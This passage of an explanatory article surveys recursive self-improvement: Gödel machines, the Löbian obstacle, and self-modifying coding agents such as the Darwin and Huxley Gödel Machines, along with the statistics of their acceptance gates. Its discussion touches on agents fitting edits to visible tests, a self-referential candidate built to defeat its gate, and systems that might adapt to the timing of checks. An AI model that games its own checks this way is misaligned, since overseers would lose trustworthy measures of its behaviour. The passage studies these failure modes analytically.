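He also describes a case where the proof is easy. The machine earns reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. He writes that between the two extremes, people usually don't know in advance whether a provable improvement exists.

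Schmidhuber defends the proof requirement by arguing that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. That is true of humans who insist on proof, but engineers often adopt changes that they can't prove are improvements, test them, and accept that some will turn out badly. A Gödel machine avoids those failures, but it also misses any good changes that it can't prove are improvements.

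### The Löbian obstacle

A Gödel machine has particular trouble proving things about its own future proofs. Suppose a rewrite improves the problem solver but leaves the axioms and the proof searcher unchanged. The new version will rewrite itself whenever it proves a target theorem. To show that these later rewrites will be good, the current version has to establish that whatever its axioms prove is true.

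Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Fallenstein and Soares analysed it using a simpler agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). The agent has a default action and a "suggester", a component that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester can propose another action, along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and the default otherwise.

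An outside observer can easily argue that this agent never does worse than its default in expected utility. It takes either the default or an action it has proved to be at least as good. But the argument assumes that everything the agent's theory, T, proves is true.

Now suppose the agent considers becoming a successor with the same design, which checks proofs in a theory T′. To approve the successor in this way, the agent has to repeat the observer's argument inside T. For each relevant statement φ, such as "this action is at least as good as the default", T has to prove:

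If T′ proves φ, then φ is true.

The successor's theory T′ cannot be T itself, because Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T already proves φ.

To see why, suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", and add the assumption "φ is false" to T. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

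An agent that trusted its own theory in this way could prove that every action, even a disastrous one, is at least as good as its default. It could also prove "0 = 1" by taking that statement as φ. An agent with a consistent theory therefore cannot have this general trust, so the argument for approving its successor fails, even when the successor is obviously safe.

Fallenstein and Soares use a version of the procrastination paradox to show why one can't simply assume the missing trust. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that a later version will. Waiting therefore seems no worse than pressing. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

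The agent has an apparent proof that each delay makes things no worse, yet it never gets what it wants. With the standard axioms of mathematics, the agent can't prove that waiting is safe, so it takes its default action and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents endless delay, but it also blocks many harmless rewrites. A solution has to allow those rewrites and still prevent the delay.

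Fallenstein and Soares then apply the obstacle to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can't prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same axioms. It also can't prove the strict target theorem, which requires a rewrite to be strictly better than continuing unchanged. For all the machine can prove, its own axioms might be inconsistent. A machine with inconsistent axioms can prove anything, so if it continued unchanged it might happen to adopt the best possible policy. The current machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a rewrite would be strictly better.

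Schmidhuber's lever example appears to avoid this second problem, because even if the unchanged machine acted perfectly from the next step on, it would already have missed a press. Replacing > with ≥ could help with a rewrite that provably behaves exactly like the current software, but such a rewrite gains nothing. For most useful rewrites, the relaxed theorem seems to have much the same problem, since a rewrite that falls short of the best policy could still be worse than one an inconsistent machine might find by chance.

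### Proposed ways round the obstacle

An agent can avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem by trusting only successors with weaker theories. Let T0 be the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later theory add the claim that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T7 can then approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T0 and can't justify another rewrite this way. Starting with a higher theory allows more rewrites, but the number is always finite. Fallenstein and Soares do not consider this a satisfactory solution.

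Fallenstein had earlier constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories. Each theory proves that the next is sound, but only for claims that a checkable condition holds in every case, such as the claim that, for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by t. An agent using these theories can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

Fallenstein and Soares show how to put comparisons of utility into this form. Rewards must be computable, and later rewards must count for less so that the total stays finite. They compare utilities with ≥, so the result supports a guarantee against regression, but not a guarantee of strict gain at every rewrite.

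Researchers use "tiling" to mean an agent's ability to create similar successors that can do the same in turn. LessWrong's *tiling agents* entry uses this definition and includes slightly better successors. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if their environment has a specific causal structure. The result helps only if the agent's real environment has that structure and the agent can prove the properties it needs.

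Another approach is to replace certainty with probability. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system of this kind, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same way as proof-based systems. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results showing such approval for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

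Another difficulty is that a successor may be far more intelligent than the agent that has to approve it. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat reliable reasoning about such successors as a separate research problem. If the agent could predict everything its successor would do, it could check those actions one by one. With a more intelligent successor, it will usually have to rely on general conclusions about how the successor reasons, which the Löbian obstacle makes hard to prove.

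### Judging changes by their effects

Even if a way round the obstacle works, the machine still has to find the proofs. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, doubt that this is practical. They argue that the designer must either supply very powerful axioms, which takes "tremendous foresight", or rely on a search that probably requires too much computation. Each proof must also show that all later rewrites will remain beneficial, which they call "extremely hard indeed". They add that the Gödel machine is too abstract to suggest which parts of a system to rewrite.

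They propose judging changes by their observed effects instead. Their architecture, AERA, stores knowledge as many small models of cause and effect. When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, the system writes new models to explain what happened and tests them. A new model starts with a low reliability rating, so it has little influence until evidence for it builds up. The system removes models that lead to bad results. Its designers prevent it from changing some parts of itself, such as the management of its motivations.

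This gives neither a hard nor a soft guarantee. The system finds out that a model is bad by acting on it and doing badly, so its performance can fall before it recovers. Nivel and colleagues aim for the best change available, not the best possible, and they admit that the rewrites could be useless if the environment is too deceptive. They still claim that the system needs no protection against destructive rewriting, because each change is small and gains influence only if it works well. That makes sudden damage less likely but doesn't rule out a slow decline.

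Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype, S1, by having it watch two people interact through avatars. In the first experiment, one person told the other to move coloured blocks. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes and then took over either role without error. The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words. S1 watched for about 20 hours, or some 8,000 turns of conversation, and again made no errors afterwards. It also learned to interrupt an interviewee who was taking too long.

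These results show that a system can learn a fairly complex task by adding and removing parts of itself without proofs, but they are much weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement. The two people were developers of the system, and the experiments measured how well S1 held a conversation, not whether it became better at learning. AERA can model its own operation to manage its resources, but S1 did not use that ability. Nivel and colleagues say it is too early to assess whether the approach scales up.

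Nobody appears to have built a full Gödel machine. Nivel and colleagues reported in 2013 that none existed, although Schmidhuber and a colleague had suggested steps towards one. In their 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues find that working self-improving systems have replaced its proof requirement with statistical estimates and benchmark results. Several of these systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, still have "Gödel" in their names.

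A Gödel machine is computable in principle, because a computer can search for proofs and check any that it finds. It is therefore misleading for Zhang and colleagues to call the original guarantees "uncomputable". No program can decide in general whether an arbitrary rewrite is an improvement, but a Gödel machine does not have to, because it leaves its software unchanged until it finds a proof.

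## Self-modifying agents that keep changes on test results

Most working systems that rely on test scores instead of proofs are coding agents. The agent usually rewrites its scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around the language model) while the model stays fixed. Because the scaffold is a program, an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at rewriting itself.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

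The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) of 2023 was an early example. Zelikman and colleagues ran its improver, a program that improves other programs, on the improver's own code and used the output as the improver for the next round. They scored each improver by how well it improved other programs, assuming that this skill would carry over to improving itself.

Under this rule, the old improver returns the best of the candidates it has just generated without comparing them with itself, so if all of them are worse, the next round starts from a worse improver. Average results on held-out problems rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 as the language model but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. STOP therefore had neither guarantee, even for measured scores.

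Later agents edit much more of their own code. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA, 2025) edits its whole codebase and builds on the best-scoring version so far. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that has agents fix real software issues.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that keeps an archive of agents instead of a single current version. The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each iteration has four steps:

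1. The system picks a parent at random from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on benchmark tasks, and stores it if it runs and can still edit code.

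A child with a low score can still enter the archive, but it is less likely to become a parent. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5 in the draw, while a childless agent that scores 20% gets about 0.05, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to be picked. The system divides each agent's weight by one plus its number of working children, so the better agent's weight also drops to 0.05 once it has nine.

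Testing happens in stages to save money. Each child first attempts ten tasks, which identifies agents that can no longer edit code. On SWE-bench, the remaining children attempt 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive then attempts another 140.

### What the runs found

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, and the SWE-bench run took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best of its descendants solved 50.0%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the starting agent scored 14.0% and the best descendant 38.0%. The changes included a tool that edits parts of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best.

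On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 points on the 50 tasks used during the search. One would expect a smaller gain on the full benchmark if the search had partly selected agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
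|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every edit, scores improved at first but soon levelled off. This is the control described in the first section, where the improver stays fixed while everything else improves. The full system's higher scores are evidence that its agents had become better at modifying agents. Its new agents were also more likely to still be able to edit code, at 51.3% compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every edit.

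Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. On Polyglot, the full system beat the variant that always edits the best agent by four of 50 tasks. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its 38.0% was not a lucky result.

The value of a change can also depend on the language model. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the original model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the modifications from the Polyglot run lost most of their benefit after the same switch. The best agent from that run scored 36.8%, and the starting agent scored 35.6%.

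### The guarantee for the archive and for a line of descent

The highest score in the archive can't fall, because the system never deletes a stored agent. The archive is therefore a soft self-improver if V is its highest recorded score and nobody revises the scores. Any system that saves a copy of its best agent has this guarantee, even if every later edit is random.

A single line of descent is neither soft nor hard recursive self-improvement. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. Their descendants later outperformed every earlier agent. Elsewhere in the run, almost half of all new agents could no longer edit code, so the system discarded them.

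On the stronger reading of the soft guarantee, the system must always reach a higher score eventually. The archive meets part of this requirement. Every stored agent without a perfect score has some chance of becoming the next parent, and its weight stays the same until it has another working child. No weight exceeds 1, and after t iterations the archive holds at most t + 1 agents, so an agent's chance of selection is at least its weight divided by t + 1. These chances add up to infinity, so in an endless run the system would select every such agent infinitely many times.

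That guarantees endless attempts, but it doesn't ensure that any of them will succeed. If the fixed language model can't write the needed edit, the archive can grow forever without producing a higher score.

### The best agent may not have the best descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, but Wang and colleagues found only a modest correlation between an agent's score and the success of its descendants. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

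An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected performance, when the run ends, of the best agent in its clade (the agent and all its descendants). The system can't observe this during the run, so it estimates it from the share of tests that the whole clade has passed so far. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 8 and 7 of 20. Agent B passes only 9, but its children pass 11 and 13. A's own score is higher than B's, 60% against 45%, but B's clade has passed 55% of its tests, compared with 45% for A's.

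For an agent without children, this estimate is just its own score, and the system gets no other evidence about the agent's descendants until it builds on that agent. To choose a parent, it draws a plausible pass rate at random for each clade and takes the highest. The draws vary more for clades with few tests, so a clade with a poor early record can still be chosen.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It adds an agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, the tree would therefore hold about 55 agents, averaging about 15 tests each.

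The clade estimate's correlation with the descendants' best performance was 0.78 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with at most 0.44 for the scores used by the two earlier systems. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the clade estimate, so that the estimate would not include part of the result it was used to predict.

They then gave all three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 tests. The starting agent scored 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 20.3% on Polyglot.

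| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more of 60 SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference in computing time is much larger, but part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel, not from choosing better parents. In a longer run with 8,000 tests, the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the same agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent.

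Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. The Huxley-Gödel Machine only estimates clade metaproductivity, so the hard guarantee doesn't apply to it.

It also lacks the archive's soft guarantee on measured scores, because it keeps testing agents after storing them. An agent that leads after passing nine of its first ten tests could drop to a 60% pass rate after more tests, even though its code hasn't changed.

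### Why rejecting every loss can block a gain

A gate that never accepts a lower score can trap a system at a local maximum. Suppose the puzzle program solves 60 tasks, and two edits together would raise this to 70. The first edit adds a better tool for changing code, but the program's instructions still describe the old tool, so the score falls to 55 and the gate rejects the edit. The second edit corrects the instructions, which helps only once the new tool is in place.

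The gate rejects the first edit, so the program can reach 70 only if a single attempt contains both edits. If each edit appears independently in 1 in 100 attempts, both appear together in 1 in 10,000. An archive would keep the version with the first edit, which scores 55. Finding that edit takes 100 attempts on average. If the system then spends a tenth of its attempts on that version, finding the second edit takes another 1,000. The total is about 1,100 attempts instead of 10,000.

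The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments fit this explanation. One variant always edits the best-scoring agent, so it never builds on a child that did worse than its parent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, while the full system reached 50.0%. Both have the same soft guarantee for their best recorded score, so the guarantee can't explain the difference.

Accepting lower-scoring children was not enough by itself. The variant without an archive kept every child that could still edit code, whatever its score, but reached only 23.0%. A bad edit made the next one harder to get right, and the system had no earlier version to go back to. The full system's archive let it follow a worse branch and still return to a better one.

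Rejecting ties can also block a later gain by discarding a change that makes the next improvement possible. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose searches for papers within a date range keep failing. The agent can't see why because its logs don't record the search requests. It edits its logging code, which doesn't fix the search, but the logs from the next run show that the dates are in the wrong format, and the agent then corrects it.

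A system called Ecdysis uses a hard rule that keeps a change only if the total training score rises, so it would reject the logging edit. A soft rule that accepts ties would keep the edit, making possible a repair that the hard rule prevents.

### Acceptance rules in current agents

Zhou and colleagues sort current systems by what they check before keeping a change. Some check only that the changed part is valid. Others check the result on one task, the total score on a benchmark, or a combination such as score and cost. Some make no separate check. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a validity check for agents that can change both their scaffold and their language model.

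The table applies the two guarantees to the measured results of six systems.

| System | Keeps a change if | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ecdysis | The total training score rises | Hard for adopted changes |
| Designer-RSI | At least one repeated task improves and no loss appears on the others | Hard for adopted changes, on those tasks |
| SEEK | Results improve on new cases, with limited losses on old ones | Neither on the old cases |
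| Darwin Gödel Machine | The new agent runs and can still edit code | Soft for the archive's best score, neither for a line of descent |
| RSI-Env | The new version is valid and runs | Neither |
| A-MEM | No separate check | Neither |

SEEK maintains instructions for evaluating search results, and A-MEM maintains linked notes that an agent can use in later tasks. Designer-RSI has the strictest rule in the table because a gain on one task can't make up for a loss on another. That rule addresses Yampolskiy's objection that a higher total can hide losses, but only for the tasks the system repeats.

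### Plateaus and regressions

RSI-Env examines what can happen when a system accepts changes without checking scores. Qu and colleagues started with a 27-billion-parameter language model and a minimal scaffold. Each run had up to ten three-hour rounds. In some runs, the system improved itself, and each accepted version carried out the next round. In others, a fixed outside agent made the changes. The researchers measured ability separately and didn't use the results to accept or reject intermediate versions.

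In one run meant to improve factual knowledge, the system's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 82.0% to 85.0% and then 88.0%. After almost 28 hours, the final version contained only two accepted updates, one to the scaffold and one to the model. During the run, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%.

In all 12 runs with a broad goal or no specified direction, the final system scored below the starting system on at least one of four benchmarks. In one run with no specified direction, an outside agent using GPT-5.6 Sol made ten accepted updates to the scaffold, and the resulting system scored lower on all four. Some of the losses were only about a percentage point, which could easily be noise, but accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

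Some runs also went long periods without an accepted change. In another run without a specified direction, the self-improving system adopted one scaffold update in 29 hours. With that update, its score rose eight points on GPQA Diamond and fell almost five on SimpleQA. The system continued to analyse its failures afterwards, but no second version followed.

Repeated self-modification can also stop for practical reasons. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, SICA had used less than half its test budget on SWE-bench when it ran into repeated errors, because its prompts no longer fitted in the language model's context window. The way the loop worked caused this plateau, so it is little evidence of whether better agents were possible.

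Researchers have since tried to improve the proposer as well as the choice of parent. In most earlier systems, an agent bases each edit on one of its own runs on one task, typically a recent failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead compares runs by different agents, so an edit can draw on what another line of descent did differently. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the procedure for proposing changes editable too, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps it fixed, along with its archive and its rule for choosing parents.

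Reported scores have kept rising. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a 2026 system that reached 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The earlier systems used other language models, so the higher score doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether their system would keep improving beyond 80 iterations.

### Where a test is available

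An agent that keeps changes based on scores needs a way to score them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as test suites, exact answers, numerical objectives or multiple-choice labels. Most of the systems that report results in science use such targets too.

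In a separate count of 55 improvement loops across 22 fields, 53 relied on tests or exact answers, simulations, or reproducing a reported result. Eight of the fields had no loop. Tan and colleagues argue that having an automatic check matters more than how much current models know about a field. In the 17 fields with suitable data, ease of checking still predicted the number of loops after they controlled for model ability, but model ability was no longer a statistically significant predictor after they controlled for ease of checking. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample is small and the researchers themselves ranked how easy each field is to check.

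A machine-checkable score can be a poor guide to ability in real work. Tan and colleagues compared six pairs of benchmarks, each pairing questions about a field with tasks closer to its practice. Scores on the practical tasks were 35 to 83 points lower, although only one pair compared results from the same system. A self-improver with a perfect guarantee on the questions might therefore make little progress on real work.

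Hiding the test from the system prevents it from fitting its changes to the answers. AIDE², for example, keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't see the official tests while solving a SWE-bench task, but the model that proposes improvements is given those tests and their results. It is instructed to suggest general improvements rather than fixes for particular issues, which reduces the risk of fitting changes to the tests but doesn't remove it.

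### The cost of checking changes

Every comparison between versions uses computing time, even if the new version is rejected. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this computation in tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. They gave six methods a stream of software and command-line tasks, and scored each method on a task before it could learn from that task. They ran every method on 194 tasks with each of two language models.

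Three methods that test their changes used 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of their self-improvement tokens on checking. In every setting, these methods used more tokens to improve themselves than to do the tasks. In one case, the method EvoSkill used about 497 million tokens to retest versions it had already stored and 182 million on its 89 assigned tasks.

The four methods that update themselves by more than simple notes put between 23.7% and 63.6% of their self-improvement tokens into versions or other material that no later task used. A rejected change isn't necessarily a waste, because the gate is meant to reject bad changes, but the tokens it used still count when judging whether the process is worthwhile.

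Zhang, Li and Wang compared these methods with a much simpler one, in which a language model could revise a short note about recent failures after every four tasks. The agent read the note before later tasks. This method didn't test whether the new note was better than the old one, so it had neither guarantee. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of all three methods that test their changes, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average.

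Strict acceptance did not always help on later tasks. In this experiment, the Meta-Harness method replaced its current version only if a candidate was more accurate on the last two or four tasks. With the GPT-6 Luna model, it solved 65.2% of the command-line tasks, slightly less than the 66.3% solved by an agent that never changed. The acceptance rule gave a hard guarantee of improvement on the tasks it checked, but those were too few to show which version would do better on the next ones.

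These streams were short, and the software tasks came in chains of 15, after which each method lost what it had learned. An improvement that takes a lot of resources therefore has few tasks in which to make up for them. If a system used the same change for thousands of tasks, checking it could take far less effort per task.

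## Never accepting a worse version against never missing a better one

A gate can go wrong by accepting a candidate that is no better than the current version, or by rejecting one that is better. A false acceptance breaks the hard guarantee on true value, and if the candidate is worse, it also breaks the soft guarantee. A missed improvement breaks neither guarantee on adopted changes, but it lengthens the waiting time.

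Suppose one in 1,000 of the puzzle program's candidates is a real improvement. A perfect gate would adopt an improvement every 1,000 attempts on average, and a gate that misses half of the improvements would adopt one every 2,000. If that second gate also accepts 5% of the other candidates, it adopts about 100 of them in the same 2,000 attempts, so about 99% of the changes it adopts are not improvements.

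A gate can avoid ever accepting a worse version by rejecting everything, or avoid ever missing a better one by accepting everything, but avoiding both errors is hard.

### Why no gate avoids both errors in general

*The Self-Improvement Problem* models agents as programs. The gate is also a program, which reads the current version and a candidate and must always stop with a decision. An agent's true value depends on what it does when it runs, however long that takes. In this general setting, every gate accepts some worse candidate or rejects some better one.

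The proof uses a very simple measure. A program has value 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0. It has value 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. The current version outputs 0, so its value is 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and, like a Gödel machine, a description of its own code. It calculates what the gate will decide about it, and then acts as follows:

- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. Its value is 0, so the gate has accepted a non-improvement.
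- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. Its value is 1, so the gate has missed an improvement.

The same argument works for any measure that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. The paper acknowledges that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide such questions about all programs.

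A further theorem shows that an apparently easier task is also impossible, in which a search procedure reads the proposer's code and only has to return one improvement if the proposer's list contains any. The proposer can put a self-referential candidate at the top of the list and fill the rest with copies of the current version. This candidate has value 0 if the procedure returns it. Otherwise it has value 1, and the procedure has missed the only improvement.

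Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. If a randomised gate were wrong at most a third of the time on every candidate, an ordinary program could run it with every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority decision. That program would be an error-free gate, which the theorem rules out.

Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions. A gate with a memory can also be defeated, because for each state of its memory, some candidate defeats it. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but that doesn't show that people would make fewer errors.

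These are worst-case results. A gate might still correctly judge every candidate that its proposer ever writes, and useful self-improvement remains possible. A gate can also give up one of the two guarantees. For example, a gate that requires a proof of improvement from sound axioms never falsely accepts a candidate, but the paper shows that it misses infinitely many real improvements.

### What a time limit restores

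The contradiction disappears if the gate evaluates only what candidates do within a time limit. The gate also needs limits on the number of candidates and on the time the proposer takes to write each one. It can then run every candidate and compare the results. A candidate designed to calculate the gate's decision would run out of time, because the gate takes longer to run than the limit it sets for each candidate. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

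With these limits, the search procedure returns only improvements and always finds one if the list contains any. But both guarantees apply only to the time-limited score, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows how that score can rise while the true value falls.

Suppose the puzzle program can at first solve all 100 puzzles but takes slightly too long on each, so it scores 0. Each edit makes it solve one puzzle fast enough to score, but also makes it fail another that it used to solve slowly. After 50 edits, its score has risen by one each time, from 0 to 50, while the number of puzzles it can solve has fallen from 100 to 50.

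This system is a hard self-improver on the measured score, but its true value falls with every version. This can happen without self-reference or an attempt to fool the gate. Repeating the test occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. It is an open question how much value a system could lose between these checks if it adapted to their timing.

### How noise produces false improvements

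In practice, a gate usually estimates even a time-limited score from a sample of tasks, so luck affects the result. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested what happens when a system keeps every change that raises its score on a small sample. The agents were language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and each proposed change was an edit to the agent's instructions. The gate used the same 40 maths problems for every decision, and a separate set of 120 showed whether each accepted change had really helped.

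In one experiment, no large improvement was available and the agents' answers varied randomly. The simple gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them failed to raise accuracy on the separate problems. One agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

ZayxShawn compared this gate with one based on a betting game. The betting gate starts with one unit of money and uses only problems that exactly one of the two versions solves. It bets half its money on the candidate on each of these problems, so the money grows by 50% if the candidate solved the problem and shrinks by 50% if the current version did. The gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches 20 units, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run with some losses.

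If the candidate is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected amount of money never rises above one unit. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is therefore at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the gate checks after every problem and stops as soon as there is enough evidence. An ordinary 5% test can't be used this way, because each extra look at the results is another chance to pass by luck.

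In another experiment, the agent began with a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. In five runs with each of two models, the betting gate accepted that change and nothing else. The simple gate accepted three or more changes per run on average, of which 30% to 42% were false. The betting gate did worse when the harmful instruction was milder. Removing it was worth about 18 points, but the betting gate gained only 14 on average, while the simple gate gained 18. These tests were small.

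The betting gate limits the risk for each candidate, not for the whole run. Suppose each acceptance independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that 100 acceptances are all correct is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so there is about a 99.4% chance of at least one error, which is enough to break the hard guarantee.

The result would be worse if 5% were the chance of accepting a bad candidate, as it is for the betting gate. The number of errors would then depend on how many bad candidates the system tries, which may be far more than 100.

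### Keeping the total risk under a limit

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and divides a fixed error budget among all the tests. With a total budget of 5%, the nth test can have an error probability of at most 0.05/(n(n + 1)). The limit is 2.5% for the first test, about 0.83% for the second and about 0.045% for the tenth.

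These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. The nth allowance is 0.05 × (1/n − 1/(n + 1)), so the middle terms cancel in the sum, leaving a total of 0.05 × n/(n + 1) after n tests. The probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, even if each decision affects which candidates come next.

The procedure has to separate the search for candidates from the final test. The system can use any data to choose a candidate, but it must then freeze both versions and compare them on newly sampled tasks. Each test uses up its share of the budget even if the candidate fails. Otherwise, the system could keep retesting until a candidate passed by luck. The system must also be unable to change the test or the record of the budget.

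The system then has a hard guarantee that, with probability at least 95%, every change it adopts is a real improvement on the chosen measure.

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a program that estimates integrals by dividing a range into intervals. Each proposed change altered the number of intervals, and the score was the share of 36 functions that the program integrated accurately enough. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. The table gives results for the looser of two accuracy requirements.

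| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts if better on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Adds a 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Adds tests with a total budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Testing candidates properly prevented many errors, but adding the shared budget to the ordinary 5% test only increased the work required. With the stricter accuracy requirement, even the eight-task check made no false acceptances. The budgeted gate reached the same final score but needed about three times as many comparisons.

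The budget had a clearer effect in simulations with artificial candidates whose true gains were known. It reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%, but the system ended with a lower true value in all four settings. When no candidate gained more than 0.10, it adopted about 0.3 improvements per run instead of 1.3, and its final value was about a quarter as high.

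Almost all the errors the budget prevented were ties. With the ordinary 5% test, at most one run in 2,000 adopted a change that made the system worse. The extra strictness therefore protected the hard guarantee but did very little for the soft one, which allows ties.

Wu and colleagues also used the method while training an image classifier. In each round, they trained copies of the current model with different learning rates, selected one, and compared it with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The first candidate was 11.9 points more accurate, so the gate accepted it. The second was 0.4 points better during development but very slightly worse in the test, so the gate rejected it.

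On separate images, the original model scored 65.36%, the accepted one 77.35%, and the rejected one 77.39%. The rejected candidate may therefore have been a tiny improvement or none at all. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to show how often the procedure makes errors. An ordinary 5% test would have made the same two decisions. Wu and colleagues now describe their earlier learning experiments as exploratory, because the records don't establish that the accepted changes passed a valid test.

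### The price in test runs

Suppose the current version passes 50% of tasks and a candidate passes 52%. If the gate runs each version n times on independent tasks, the difference between their measured pass rates has a standard error of about 0.707/√n. With a one-sided 5% test, the gate accepts the candidate only if the measured difference is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero.

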